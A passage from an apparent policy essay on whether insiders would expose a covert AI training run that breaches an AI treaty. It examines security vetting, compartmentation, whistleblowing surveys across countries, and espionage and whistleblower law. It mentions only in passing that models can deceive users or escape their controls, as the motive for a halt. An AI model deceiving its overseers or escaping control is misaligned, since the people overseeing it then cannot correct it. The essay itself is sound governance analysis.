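All these checks cover a person's past, but many people who disclosed secrets had no reason to do so when they were hired. Chang worked on Taiwan's program for well over a decade before becoming an informant, and Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project willingly and left when its purpose changed. The staff of an AI laboratory might also pass vetting years before their country signs a treaty, so nobody would have asked them about it.

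If only three of the ten future disclosers already have a motive when tested, a test that catches 80% of people with a motive will find two or three of the ten and miss seven or eight. A more accurate test would do little to catch the seven who develop a motive later.

The US government has responded by checking people continuously. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which handles most US clearances, automatically searches records on people who already hold one. In May 2026 it dropped periodic reinvestigations for defence contractors and now asks them to update their questionnaires every five years (Smith 2026, *DCSA Revises Continuous Vetting Requirements for Defense Contractors*). It has also begun using AI for small decisions in background checks before a person looks at the result. The agency says this is cutting checks from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta 2026, *AI is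 taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*).

It is less clear how well the agency deals with what it finds. Jamison (2026) writes in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* that contractors complained and asked for figures on how the agency manages and resolves alerts.

Records can reveal an arrest, a bankruptcy or an unexplained fortune, but they are unlikely to show that an engineer changed her mind after adding up some logs. A covert program would probably also monitor conversations and computer use.

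### Limiting what each person knows

Compartmentation limits what each insider knows, so it doesn't require a government to predict anyone's behaviour. One team might tune the software without knowing how many chips will run it, and another might maintain the chips without knowing what they compute. Only a few managers would see both the total number of chips and the declaration to the inspectorate.

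If 20 of the 200 staff understand that the program breaks the treaty, and each has a 1% chance of disclosing it, the chance of exposure is 18%. The chance would be the same if all 200 understood and each had a 0.1% chance of disclosing it. A government that can't measure loyalty may find it much easier to limit that understanding to a tenth of its staff than to make every member ten times less likely to speak.

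But compartmentation hurts the work, because people can't fix problems they can't see. General Groves wanted it enforced strictly throughout the Manhattan Project, but Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, insisted that its scientists be able to discuss the whole weapon at regular meetings. Klaus Fuchs, who was spying for the Soviet Union, was one of the scientists who could attend. Large training runs have the same problem. The researcher learned the run's true size because a job stalled and somebody had to read the logs to restart it. People who repair things tend to see work from several compartments, so a government would be wise to vet them more carefully than their rank suggests.

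Inspectors could also weaken compartmentation by showing engineers the declarations about their own work, as Baker and colleagues propose, because the declarations contain information about that work that engineers aren't given on the job.

AI might weaken compartmentation or strengthen it. An assistant that can search all of a laboratory's files could help an honest insider piece together facts from several teams, but it would also record every question she asked. And if AI systems take over repairing stalled computing jobs, fewer people will need to open the logs.

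### What AI companies do now

AI companies have been much more open internally than weapons laboratories, partly because the field grew out of universities. *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (NDTV) cites people who told Reuters that, until recently, anyone with access to OpenAI's main code repository could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls.

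OpenAI had already tried something closer to compartmentation. While it was developing its o1 model, only approved employees could discuss the project, and only in certain parts of the office. Ferra.ru's *OpenAI усилила меры безопасности на фоне угроз шпионажа* reports that by mid-2025 the company also kept critical systems offline and used fingerprint scanners on some rooms. In August 2026 an executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers onto security work, a source told Reuters.

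On 30 September 2026, a security sweep found a recording device behind the television in a conference room that OpenAI's executives used. Somebody had plugged it into a USB port and hidden it in toilet paper. According to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company*, security cameras filmed an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, looking behind the television on 5 October, and staff found a similar device in his bag the same day. The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

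Alfozan, a Saudi citizen, had joined the company in 2025. The Hindustan Times' *Arrested OpenAI engineer was in touch with a member of Saudi royal* reports that his base salary was $385,000. Prosecutors say a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI venture, and that he replied he wouldn't leave until his stock vested. They also say he used an AI tool meant for employees to look up which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers.

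The Saudi engineer has not yet been tried, and his motive is in dispute. He faces up to five years in prison on a charge of intercepting conversations, but the complaint doesn't accuse him of spying. Prosecutors wrote that he may have wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government, or both. His lawyers pointed out that he was about to have an interview for US citizenship (The Straits Times, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*). A judge first ordered him held as a flight risk, but he was out on bond by 25 November (Combs, 2026, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*). OpenAI said in a statement that it had no sign that he had taken code or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model (Quinn, *Saudi OpenAI employee charged with bugging ChatGPT owner's headquarters*).

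The case is poor evidence about whistleblowers because it has almost nothing to do with conscience, but it is somewhat better evidence about detection. A clearance investigation would have asked about his foreign ties, but many innocent engineers also have relatives abroad and job offers from their home countries. A search of the room exposed the device. If the allegations are true, his unvested shares, a form of pay meant to retain staff, also kept him at OpenAI longer.

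Even so, cases like this change the rules for everyone. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing AI secrets on behalf of China. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that, after the OpenAI arrest, researchers called for tighter controls on what AI companies' employees can see. Such controls would be a sensible defence against theft, but they would also give a laboratory much of what it needs to later hide a training run from its own staff.

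### What strict vetting costs

Some of the people most likely to report a covert program are people it badly needs. Someone who fears ASI may have spent years learning how models deceive their users or escape their controls. Korbak and Balesni, for instance, were experts on reading a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. A program that excluded everyone like them would have fewer people who could recognise a dangerous model, and perhaps nobody willing to tell the managers to stop. If that led to an accident, the program would be harder to hide.

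Some governments might accept the risk, or hire worried specialists and watch them closely. Others might persuade such specialists that they can do more good inside. The 2003 committee warned that screening can drive away people with scarce, valuable skills, including loyal ones who fear failing the test by mistake.

The United States would lose even more candidates by excluding people with foreign ties. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute, estimated that in 2022 about 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degrees in China and only 37% in the United States. These figures are several years old, and a first degree only roughly indicates where someone comes from. If a program took only people with American first degrees, it would lose 630 of every 1,000 candidates. If it also rejected everyone who gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely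 bad outcome from AI, as 38% of conference researchers did in 2023, about 230 would be left. This assumes that the two traits are unrelated, which nobody has checked.

US officials don't have to be that strict. They can clear naturalised citizens, and dual citizenship alone doesn't disqualify anyone under the guidelines. A program under enough pressure would probably make exceptions for its best people. China would have less need for exceptions, because Chinese institutions already draw most of their top AI researchers from Chinese universities.

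## Are people in some countries more willing to expose their government?

American and Chinese insiders who got through the vetting would face very different risks if they spoke. Surveys show only modest differences between countries in how people view whistleblowing, and don't establish whether culture, law or fear causes them. They are also a distant analogy, because they cover bribes, tax evasion and company fraud rather than state secrets. But a Chinese insider has fewer people to tell and less chance of getting away, so exposure is probably more likely in the United States. Silence from China would then be weaker evidence that it was keeping to a treaty than silence from the United States.

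### What people approve of

In 2006, Park, Blenkinsopp and colleagues surveyed 759 social-science students in South Korea, Turkey and Britain for *Cultural orientation and attitudes towards different forms of whistleblowing*. The students read about a man who discovers by chance that his company's sales department has evaded tax, then rated different ways of reporting it from 1 (strongly disapprove) to 5 (strongly approve).

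| Way of reporting | South Korea (284 students) | Turkey (230) | Britain (245) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To someone inside the company | 3.49 | 3.69 | 3.97 |
| To outsiders | 2.53 | 2.85 | 2.38 |
| Under his own name | 2.66 | 2.94 | 2.87 |
| Anonymously | 3.23 | 2.98 | 2.99 |

In a comparison of students in three countries, the British students approved least of reporting wrongdoing to outsiders, even though Britain is the most individualist of the three on the usual measure. Researchers often expect more disapproval in collectivist cultures, which put the group's goals first, because whistleblowing disrupts the group. Anonymity mattered more to the Korean students than to the others.

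These gaps are small compared with the disagreements among students from the same country. The published figures imply that nationality accounts for less than 5% of the variation in approval of outside reporting. An inspectorate could therefore infer very little about an insider's views from her nationality alone, and someone who approves of another person's report may still be unwilling to make one.

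### What people say they would do, and what they did

In Oelrich's survey of employees in China, Germany and Russia, Russians were somewhat less likely than Germans to say they would report a serious economic crime. Among people who had actually suspected one, nationality had no detectable effect on whether they reported it. But that group had only about 230 people across the three countries, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference.

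*Taking it outside* (Oelrich and Erlebach, 2021) found the opposite pattern among 475 employees in China and 467 in India. Stated intentions did not clearly differ, but Indian respondents who had suspected fraud or corruption were more likely than Chinese respondents to have reported it. The difference may have more to do with access to reporting systems than with culture. Both countries require listed companies to have such a system, and about 81% of the Indian respondents worked for listed companies, compared with 19% of the Chinese.

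The largest surveys come from Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation. *People and Corruption* (2017) is based on interviews with nearly 22,000 people in 16 countries and territories of the Asia Pacific region. Only 7% of those who had paid a bribe had reported it to the authorities. In Europe and Central Asia, the figure was about one in five (Transparency International, 2016). Both figures are self-reported, and a citizen who has had to pay a bribe is in a different position from an engineer who knows about a covert AI program.

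Optimism about fighting corruption doesn't seem to lead many people to report it. Transparency International Cambodia found that 68% of Cambodians thought ordinary citizens could make a difference, but only 2.5% of those who had paid a bribe had reported it.

### Culture, trust, law or fear?

Differences between countries could have at least four causes. People may learn different values about loyalty and authority. They may differ in how much they trust anyone to act on a report, which is $p$ in the inequality. Their laws may protect them to different degrees, and they may be more or less afraid regardless of those laws.

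A comparison of three countries can't choose between these explanations. Three countries can be ranked in six ways, so an explanation that predicts a ranking has a one-in-six chance of being right by luck. If four unrelated explanations each predict a ranking, the chance that at least one of them fits by luck is

$$1-\left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^4 \approx 52\%$$

Park and colleagues could test the cultural explanation more directly because they also measured each student's values. Nationality mattered more than those values, and the same value could have opposite effects in different countries. Students who took pleasure in other people's company and happiness were more favourable to outside reporting in South Korea but less favourable in Turkey. They suggest that law and the job market may explain some of the national differences. However, their measures of culture were limited. The one meant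 to capture loyalty and respect for hierarchy consisted of three statements about duty to one's family.

*A Comparative Study of the Whistleblowing Activities* (Clark, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives better support for a cultural effect. Personal ties had more effect on willingness to report among Chinese and Taiwanese respondents than among Americans and Russians. China and Taiwan have very different laws and governments but share a language and many customs, so culture is a plausible reason for the similarity. The influence of personal ties would matter in a small covert program whose staff had worked together for years.

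The data on fear of retaliation are harder to interpret. Transparency International's *Global Corruption Barometer* (2020) found that 54% of people across 17 Asian countries expected retaliation if they reported corruption. South Korea had the highest share, at 69%, although it is a democracy and has had a whistleblower protection law since 2011. In Myanmar, where the army seized power a few months later, 67% said they could report corruption without fear.

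European answers are just as puzzling. More than 40% of people in Britain thought that corruption went unreported because people were too scared of the consequences, compared with an average of 36% in the Asia Pacific region, according to Transparency International UK's *Fear of consequences preventing Brits from reporting corruption* (2016). Transparency International (2021) conducted 40,600 interviews in the European Union and found that 45% of people feared reprisals for reporting corruption. The share in Malta was 56%, and MaltaToday's *Fear of retaliation* lists seven other member states where it was higher.

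Survey respondents may be comparing their country with what they expect of it, or thinking of different kinds of corruption. Someone who is frightened may tell a stranger on the phone that everything is fine. National averages of reported fear are therefore a poor guide to how dangerous it is to speak out.

Comparing people within one country avoids some of these problems, because they live under the same laws. *Taking it outside* found that people who feared retaliation more were more likely to choose an outside channel over an internal one, with no clear difference between China and India after controlling for other factors. *The effects of retaliation on whistleblowing intentions in China banking industry* (2020) also found that fear was the main predictor of intentions to report externally among 471 Chinese bank employees. Fear therefore seems to influence where people report in both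 countries, but these studies don't show how much of the gap between two countries fear explains.

### Why a nation isn't one personality

People in the same country may expose their government in one period and not in another. For decades almost nobody exposed the Soviet weapons programs from inside, but between 1989 and 1993 several scientists did. Russian culture can hardly have changed that much in four years, whereas the risks of speaking and the chance of being heard changed enormously. A generalization like "Chinese people don't inform on the state" can't explain such changes, and it treats more than a billion people as if they shared one character.

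Survey answers can also change too quickly for national character to explain them. In late 2016, more than three-quarters of people in Taiwan thought that ordinary citizens could make a difference against corruption, among the highest shares in the region. By mid-2020 only 39% did, the lowest share among the 17 countries surveyed. Different companies carried out the two surveys, which may account for part of the drop.

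Some Chinese insiders have exposed what their government was hiding. In April 2003, as SARS spread, China's health minister claimed that Beijing had only a dozen cases. Jiang Yanyong, a senior army surgeon, knew that a single military hospital had about 60. He sent a letter to two television stations, which didn't broadcast it, but the American magazine *Time* obtained it. Within weeks the government had dismissed the minister and Beijing's mayor. Jiang was a hero at home until the army detained him the following year for urging China's leaders to reassess the 1989 Tiananmen killings.

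Others have informed in secret, even under threat of execution. The New York Times reported in 2017 that China had killed at least a dozen CIA sources between 2010 and 2012 and imprisoned others. Those people were spies, and their motives are mostly unknown.

### An AI insider in the United States and in China

Suppose the researcher with the training log has a counterpart in China who finds the same discrepancy. The two women could be equally worried about ASI and equally patriotic, yet choose differently because of where they live.

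| Condition | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Press | Newspapers can usually publish secrets, though prosecutors pursue their sources | The Communist Party controls the domestic press and blocks many foreign sites |
| Courts | Trials are mostly public, and judges sometimes rule against the government | Courts answer to the Party and hear secrets cases in private |
| Leaving the country | Staff with clearances must report foreign travel | Staff who handle secrets need permission to travel |
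| Surveillance | Investigators usually need a warrant to read a citizen's private messages, but cleared staff accept monitoring at work | State security officers face few outside checks |
| Heaviest penalty for passing secrets to foreigners | Life, or death in rare circumstances | Life, or death if the harm is especially grave |
| Relatives | Investigators may question them | Police may detain them or stop them from travelling |

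The heaviest penalties for spying are similar on paper in China and the United States, but the United States hasn't executed a spy since 1953. In March 2025 China's Ministry of State Security announced that a court had sentenced a former research-institute engineer to death for selling secrets to a foreign intelligence agency. China's criminal law also has a separate offence of giving state secrets to an organisation or person outside the country, which normally carries five to ten years in prison. This offence applies even if the recipient isn't an enemy, so it could cover a report to an international inspectorate unless China made an exception.

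The biggest practical difference may be how hard it is to leave the country. Under China's revised State Secrets Law, in force since May 2024, people who have handled secrets face limits on travel and new jobs for a time even after they quit. Some people in China's AI industry already face similar travel limits, without any treaty in place. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that some staff of the AI company DeepSeek had to hand in their passports. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that China had barred two founders of the AI company Manus from leaving while it reviewed the company's sale to Meta.

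These limits seem aimed at keeping talent and technology in China, but they would also make it harder for a whistleblower to leave. Pasechnik walked into an embassy on his first trip abroad, and the CIA flew Chang out of Taiwan. A researcher whose employer holds her passport can't easily escape either way, so the draft treaty's promise of asylum would help her much less than it would help an American.

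An insider in China would also have to consider her family. In 2014 Chinese police detained the journalist Gao Yu and her son, accusing her of sending a secret Party document to a news site abroad. Gao confessed on television, then said at her trial that she had done so to protect her son.

China encourages people to report wrongdoing to the state. Its anti-corruption agencies said they received about 3.5 million complaints and tips in 2023, around a million of which accused someone of misconduct. Oelrich and Erlebach explain that Chinese labour law lets courts reinstate dismissed whistleblowers, and that rules from 2014 and 2016 offer protection and rewards. The Ministry of State Security also pays citizens for tips about spies. A Chinese engineer might be quite willing to report a training run that a company or province was hiding from Beijing, and could expect a reward. Reporting a run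 would get her into trouble only if Beijing had ordered it.

An American insider is in a better position but still isn't safe. The United States also prosecutes people who disclose secrets, even when they say they acted in the public interest. In April 2025 the Justice Department dropped a rule that had largely stopped prosecutors from seizing reporters' records in leak cases. In January 2026, FBI agents searched a Washington Post reporter's home while investigating a government contractor accused of keeping classified documents. American secrets can last for years too. The NSA collected Americans' phone records in bulk under secret court orders from 2006, but the public first saw one of those orders in 2013.

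### What unequal exposure does to a treaty

If cheating is more likely to come to light in one country, silence means different things in the two. Let $c$ be the chance that a country is cheating before anyone considers what insiders have said, and $e$ the chance that an insider would expose it if it were. If nobody reports anything, and insiders never make false reports, the chance that the country is cheating becomes

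$$\frac{c(1-e)}{c(1-e)+(1-c)}$$

Suppose we initially put the chance that each country is cheating at 20%. If $e$, the chance that an insider would expose cheating, is 60% in the United States and 5% in China, silence from insiders lowers our estimate to 9% for the United States and 19% for China. These values of $e$ are invented, but with any large gap between them, silence is stronger evidence against cheating in the country with the higher $e$.

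The gap could undermine the treaty even if both countries complied. In the earlier model of the race argument, a country that thinks being left behind is six times as bad as spoiling a working treaty should comply only if it is at least 86% sure that its rival is complying. After a year of silence from insiders, China could be 91% sure that the United States is complying, but the United States could be only 81% sure about China. China would then have good reason to keep complying, while American officials could conclude that they should start building in secret.

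American critics of the treaty would probably call it unfair that their country would run a much greater risk of getting caught for the same violation. They would have a point, although the United States would also benefit from its openness, because a reassured rival has less reason to race. Chinese officials could argue that the whistleblower clauses mainly help foreign intelligence services recruit Chinese scientists. This worry is plausible, since in May 2025 the CIA published videos in Mandarin urging Chinese officials to contact it.

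The usual reply to the fairness complaint is that insiders are only one source of evidence, and other methods can make up the difference. Suppose satellites, chip records and inspections would catch half of all American violations, independently of insiders. A violation would then escape notice $0.4 \times 0.5 = 20\%$ of the time. For Chinese violations to escape no more often, the other methods would have to catch

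$$1-\frac{0.20}{0.95} \approx 79\%$$

of them instead of half. That would mean more inspections or better monitoring in China than in the United States. Beijing might well reject rules that treated it worse on paper, even if they only gave both sides equal confidence. The treaty could set the same high standard for both countries instead, at greater cost and with more intrusion into American laboratories.

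A treaty could also try to make insiders' chances of speaking more equal across countries. The compulsory visits that Baker and colleagues propose would help most where private contact with inspectors is hardest. Member states could promise not to hold AI workers' passports, and some interviews could take place in a third country. Staff with families at home would still be under pressure, and a government determined to cheat would send only people it trusted.

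Other detection methods can best compensate for a lack of insider reports when looking for large training runs, which need buildings, power and thousands of chips. They are much less useful for finding forbidden research on a few chips, which Scher thinks no existing method could reliably detect. If Chinese insiders couldn't speak, the United States might have almost no evidence about such research in China, while a similar American project would still risk exposure by its own staff.

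## Is exposing a breach of a ratified treaty treason or compliance?

An American insider who exposed a covert AI program that breached a ratified treaty would be holding her government to its commitment, but the government could still send her to prison. In Germany and Britain, too, revealing the state's breach of a treaty can be a crime. In the United States, the crime would almost never be treason in the strict sense, and its seriousness would depend mostly on whom she told.

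People often conflate three questions about such disclosures: whether the treaty binds the state, whether it protects the individual, and whether domestic law excuses the disclosure. A ratified treaty binds the state, which can't use its own laws to excuse a breach. But the state owes that duty to the other governments that joined. The whistleblower protections in Article X of the draft AI treaty would also be a promise between governments. If the United States jailed a researcher for reporting a breach, China could protest, but an American judge might have no power to free her.

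Trials over state secrets are a closer analogy for the insider's position than most workplace research, because the defendants revealed things their governments badly wanted hidden. But no court seems to have tried anyone for reporting a breach to a treaty's inspectorate.

### What a treaty is worth in an American court

José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, was on death row in Texas for murder. The police had never told him he could contact his consulate, although a treaty the United States had ratified required them to. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that American courts had to review his case and those of about 50 other Mexicans. President George W. Bush then told state courts to comply.

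In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court accepted that this ruling bound the United States internationally. It still held that Texas could ignore it, because the treaties weren't self-executing, meaning courts couldn't enforce them until Congress passed a law implementing them. It also held that the president couldn't order Texas to comply. Texas executed Medellín that August.

An AI treaty would probably need an implementing law too, and that law might not pass until after ratification. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress didn't pass a law to implement it until October 1998. An insider who relied on Article X during such a gap would have her government's promise, but a court might not be able to enforce it.

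### Treason, espionage and the approved route

The US Constitution limits treason to making war on the United States or "adhering to their Enemies, giving them Aid and Comfort". A conviction needs two witnesses to the same act or a confession in open court. Lawyers generally take "enemies" to mean countries with which the United States is at war or in open hostilities, so a rival that has signed a treaty with it wouldn't count. Even Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, executed in 1953 over atomic secrets, were convicted of conspiracy to commit espionage rather than treason.

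Prosecutors would turn to the Espionage Act of 1917 instead. Giving national defence information to someone who isn't entitled to it carries up to ten years in prison per count. The maximum rises to life in prison, or death in narrow circumstances, for giving it to a foreign government or its citizens with reason to believe that it will harm the United States or help another nation. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled that helping another nation is enough, even without harm to the United States. Evidence of a treaty breach would nearly always help the partner that the government had cheated. Insiders who reported to an international inspectorate could also face the heavier penalty, since many of its inspectors would be foreign citizens.

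The Espionage Act has no public-interest defence. At Daniel Ellsberg's 1973 trial for copying the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, his lawyer asked him why he had done it, but the judge wouldn't let him answer. The judge later dismissed the case because of government misconduct.

A 2009 executive order forbids officials to classify information in order to conceal violations of law, but it probably gives the researcher little defence. Officials could say they classified the training run to protect national security, not to hide a breach. Under *Medellín*, they could add that the run broke no domestic law. The main sections of the Espionage Act also cover information "relating to the national defense", whether or not anyone classified it properly.

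Under a 1998 law, employees and contractors of American intelligence agencies can report a serious abuse or violation to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. Later rules ban reprisals against people who use this route. In 2019, an inspector general judged a complaint about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president to be credible and urgent, but the acting intelligence director kept it from Congress for weeks on the Justice Department's advice. A president who had ordered a covert AI program would have far more reason to delay a complaint about it.

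### Ossietzky and the German exception

In 1931, Germany convicted Carl von Ossietzky, editor of the political weekly *Die Weltbühne*, for much the same thing the researcher is considering. In March 1929 he had published an article by Walter Kreiser suggesting that the government was secretly paying for military aviation, which the Treaty of Versailles banned. After a closed trial, the country's highest court sentenced both men to 18 months in prison for betraying military secrets.

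Germany had passed the Versailles treaty into its own law in 1919, so a court could have found that the hidden aircraft program was illegal at home too. But the court in those years held that a secret was protected even if it concerned something illegal, and that a loyal citizen could seek to have the law enforced only through domestic authorities, never by informing foreign governments. Ossietzky had informed the German public, but foreign governments could read his magazine as well.

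He left prison in an amnesty in December 1932. The Nazis arrested him two months later and sent him to concentration camps. He won the Nobel Peace Prize for 1935 and died in custody in 1938. Germany's highest criminal court refused to reopen his case in 1992.

West Germany rewrote its treason law in 1968. Under section 93(2) of the current *Criminal Code* (1998), a violation of an international arms control agreement isn't a state secret if Germany is keeping it secret from its treaty partners. On the face of it, an editor who published Kreiser's article today wouldn't be revealing a state secret.

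Section 97a removes much of this protection. Anyone who passes an illegal secret to a foreign power or its intermediary, and so creates a risk of serious harm to Germany's external security, faces the same penalty as for treason, which is at least a year in prison and up to life in especially serious cases. A German insider is therefore safer disclosing a breach to newspapers than to the country Germany is deceiving.

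The code can also punish honest mistakes. Suppose a German researcher reveals a training run that, unknown to her, the inspectorate had secretly approved. Under section 97b, she escapes punishment only if she wasn't to blame for the mistake, meant to stop a violation, and chose an appropriate way of doing so. Disclosure typically isn't appropriate unless she first asked a member of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, to remedy the supposed violation. Officials, and others under a formal duty of secrecy, must also have gone to a supervisor. The question that the researcher asked her manager might help her here, even though it made her easier to identify.

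### Is an AI treaty an arms limit?

The German exception would help an AI insider only if a court treated the treaty as an arms control agreement. The draft by Scher and colleagues contains reasons for and against doing so. They write that AI might undermine nuclear deterrence, encourage first strikes or help people build biological weapons, which are classic reasons for arms control. But they want a halt mainly because AI could escape human control, which makes the draft look more like a safety rule.

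Their limits also cover things few people would call arms. The draft bans clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalent chips outside monitored sites, and 16 of those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a chatbot model that anyone can download, took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train, four times the proposed cap. A court might accept that a treaty on military AI is an arms limitation treaty but doubt that a treaty covering every large training run is one.

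In Germany, whether the treaty counts as an arms limit would matter most if the insider told a journalist. If it does, a covert training run that breaches it isn't a state secret. If it doesn't, revealing the run to the public could mean six months to five years in prison, provided that this seriously endangered Germany's external security. Telling a rival country about the run could be punished as severely as treason in either case. The German parliament could settle in advance whether the treaty is an arms limit with one sentence in the law approving it.

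### Britain, Canada and the European court

In 1984, Clive Ponting, a British defence official, sent an opposition member of parliament documents about the sinking of an Argentine warship. The law at the time allowed officials to disclose information to anyone they had a duty to tell "in the interest of the State". The judge told the jury that the state's interest meant the policy of the government of the day, but the jury acquitted Ponting.

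Parliament replaced that law in 1989 with one that has no public-interest defence, and the country's highest court confirmed this in 2002. Juries can still acquit, and prosecutors can still drop charges. In 2004 prosecutors dropped the case against Katharine Gun, a translator who had leaked an American request for help in spying on United Nations diplomats, after her lawyers asked for the government's legal advice on the Iraq war. Ordinary unauthorised disclosure carries up to two years in prison, but since 2023 passing protected information to help a foreign power can carry a life sentence.

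Canada has a limited defence for intelligence staff and others permanently bound to secrecy who disclose secrets. They must have been trying to reveal a federal crime that someone was committing in an official role, and the public interest in knowing must outweigh the harm. They must normally have told their department first and then a review body, unless the disclosure was needed to prevent death or serious injury. Breaking an AI treaty would count only if Canada had made it a federal crime. The defence also doesn't cover the separate offence of giving secrets to a foreign entity.

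The European Court of Human Rights is more generous. In *Guja v. Moldova* (2008), it ruled for a press officer fired for giving a newspaper letters that showed political pressure on prosecutors. The court considers whether the person had another effective channel, how much the public needed to know, whether the information was genuine, how much harm the disclosure did, why the person acted, and how severe the punishment was.

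In 2013 the court applied this test to an intelligence officer, Constantin Bucur, who had revealed illegal phone tapping in Romania. He first went to a member of the parliamentary committee that oversaw his agency, who told him the committee would do nothing and advised him to hold a press conference. The court found that his conviction violated his freedom of expression. The ruling is encouraging for an insider whose own legislature won't act, but Bucur told his fellow citizens rather than a foreign body, and the court has no authority over the United States or China.

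### What AI whistleblower laws cover

Laws written for AI workers mostly protect their jobs, and none of the main ones was designed for an insider who reveals a state secret.

| Law | Status | Whom it protects | Whom they can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Some safety staff; all employees for breaches of SB 53 itself | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and people at the company with authority over them or power to investigate |
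| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Still a bill | Current and former employees and contractors | Federal officials, including Congress, and the employer |
| EU whistleblower rules and AI Act | In force | Staff, contractors and others who report breaches of EU law | The employer, public authorities and, as a last resort, the public |

In California, safety staff can report a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk". Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes these staff, called "covered employees", as the people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, but says it's unclear who fits that description.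 An early draft also covered contractors and board members, but the San Francisco Public Press reports that a late amendment removed them.

California's SB 53 probably doesn't cover the researcher. Her job is to fix stalled training runs rather than manage risk, and exceeding a treaty's cap isn't itself a breach of the law. SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and a failed Utah bill used the same threshold, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) records. Her run of $3 \times 10^{24}$ is about 33 times smaller, so the law wouldn't apply to a new laboratory that had never trained anything bigger.

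SB 53 also requires large developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, they must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and brief their officers and directors at least quarterly, excluding any the report accuses. This could work well if one executive is hiding a danger from the others. But in a covert program, the people who receive the report may all have approved the violation.

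The federal bill was still pending in November 2026. Its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, had tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that the bill is meant to stop employers from retaliating, so it wouldn't stop a prosecutor. If Congress hadn't implemented the treaty, the bill might not cover a report that a company had broken it, because the report might show neither a violation of federal law nor a failure to deal with a specific danger. Bullock and Arnold note that the bill wouldn't protect disclosures to the media or watchdog groups. AIWI, which campaigns for AI whistleblowers, wants the bill to protect public disclosure when other reporting has failed or the danger is imminent and serious.

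Democrats won both houses of Congress in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and any bill that hasn't passed when they take over in January will have to start again. In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three other serious federal bills on advanced AI. None of them would override stronger state laws, so SB 53's protections should survive if one passed.

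A treaty would partly answer the complaint in the "right to warn" letter that many AI risks weren't yet illegal. Once an implementing law banned large training runs, a worker who reported one would be reporting a crime. She would still have to prove that any punishment was retaliation. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that this would be almost impossible to prove in the case of a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January, within weeks of her raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a colleague, which she denies.

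European rules allow more, because a person can go public if the authorities don't act in time or if the danger is imminent. But they don't affect national protection of classified information, and the EU's AI Act doesn't cover AI used only for military or national security purposes. A government could avoid these rules by calling a covert program a defence project.

### A right and duty to report

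In the early 1990s Joseph Rotblat, who had left the Manhattan Project in 1944, proposed that a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons should give every citizen the right and the duty to report violations to an international authority. Each country would have to write this into its own law. American disarmament researchers had suggested similar schemes in the late 1950s under names such as "inspection by the people".

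A right of this kind would settle the question *Medellín* leaves open, because the researcher could rely on a domestic statute. Her government could repeal the statute, but doing so openly would warn every other member of the treaty that something was wrong. The government could also act in secret, as Russia did with its retroactive decree against Mirzayanov.

The duty is more controversial. It would make staying silent an offence, which adds a term to the inequality. If $f$ is the chance that someone later punishes her for silence, and $S$ is that punishment, she speaks if

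$$pB + R + C + fS > L + qP$$

The cheating government won't prosecute people for keeping its secret, so $f$ is close to zero while that government stays in power. The duty would matter more if she expected a new government or a successful inspection. It might also ease her conscience, since her own country would have obliged her to report. But it could punish people who kept quiet out of justified fear, and citizens of countries with a history of police informers may object to any law that requires them to inform.

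The Nuremberg trials are a partial precedent for such a duty. The judges held that individuals have international duties that come before obedience to their state, but they were dealing with aggressive war and atrocities, which are very different from an oversized training run. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, Rotblat said that whistleblowing should become part of scientists' ethos, and acknowledged, with Vanunu in mind, that whistleblowers could suffer severely for it.

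### One log, four recipients

Suppose the researcher shows the log to a legislator, then a journalist, then the inspectorate, and finally the rival state. The table applies if her government ordered the run, it counts as a defence secret, and no new law protects her. The German prison terms apply only if there is also a serious risk to external security.

| Whom she tells | United States | Germany, if the treaty is an arms limit | Germany, if it isn't |
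|---|---|---|---|
| A legislator | Lawful through the approved route, risky outside it | Not a state secret | Uncertain, but often the expected step before telling outsiders |
| A journalist | Up to 10 years per count | Not a state secret, though other secrecy rules may apply | Six months to five years, more in serious cases |
| The inspectorate | Unsettled; 10 years, or life if it counts as telling a foreign state | Unsettled; possibly the same penalty as treason | Unsettled; possibly treason |
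| The rival state | Up to life, or death in narrow circumstances | Same penalty as treason: at least a year, up to life | Treason: at least a year, up to life |

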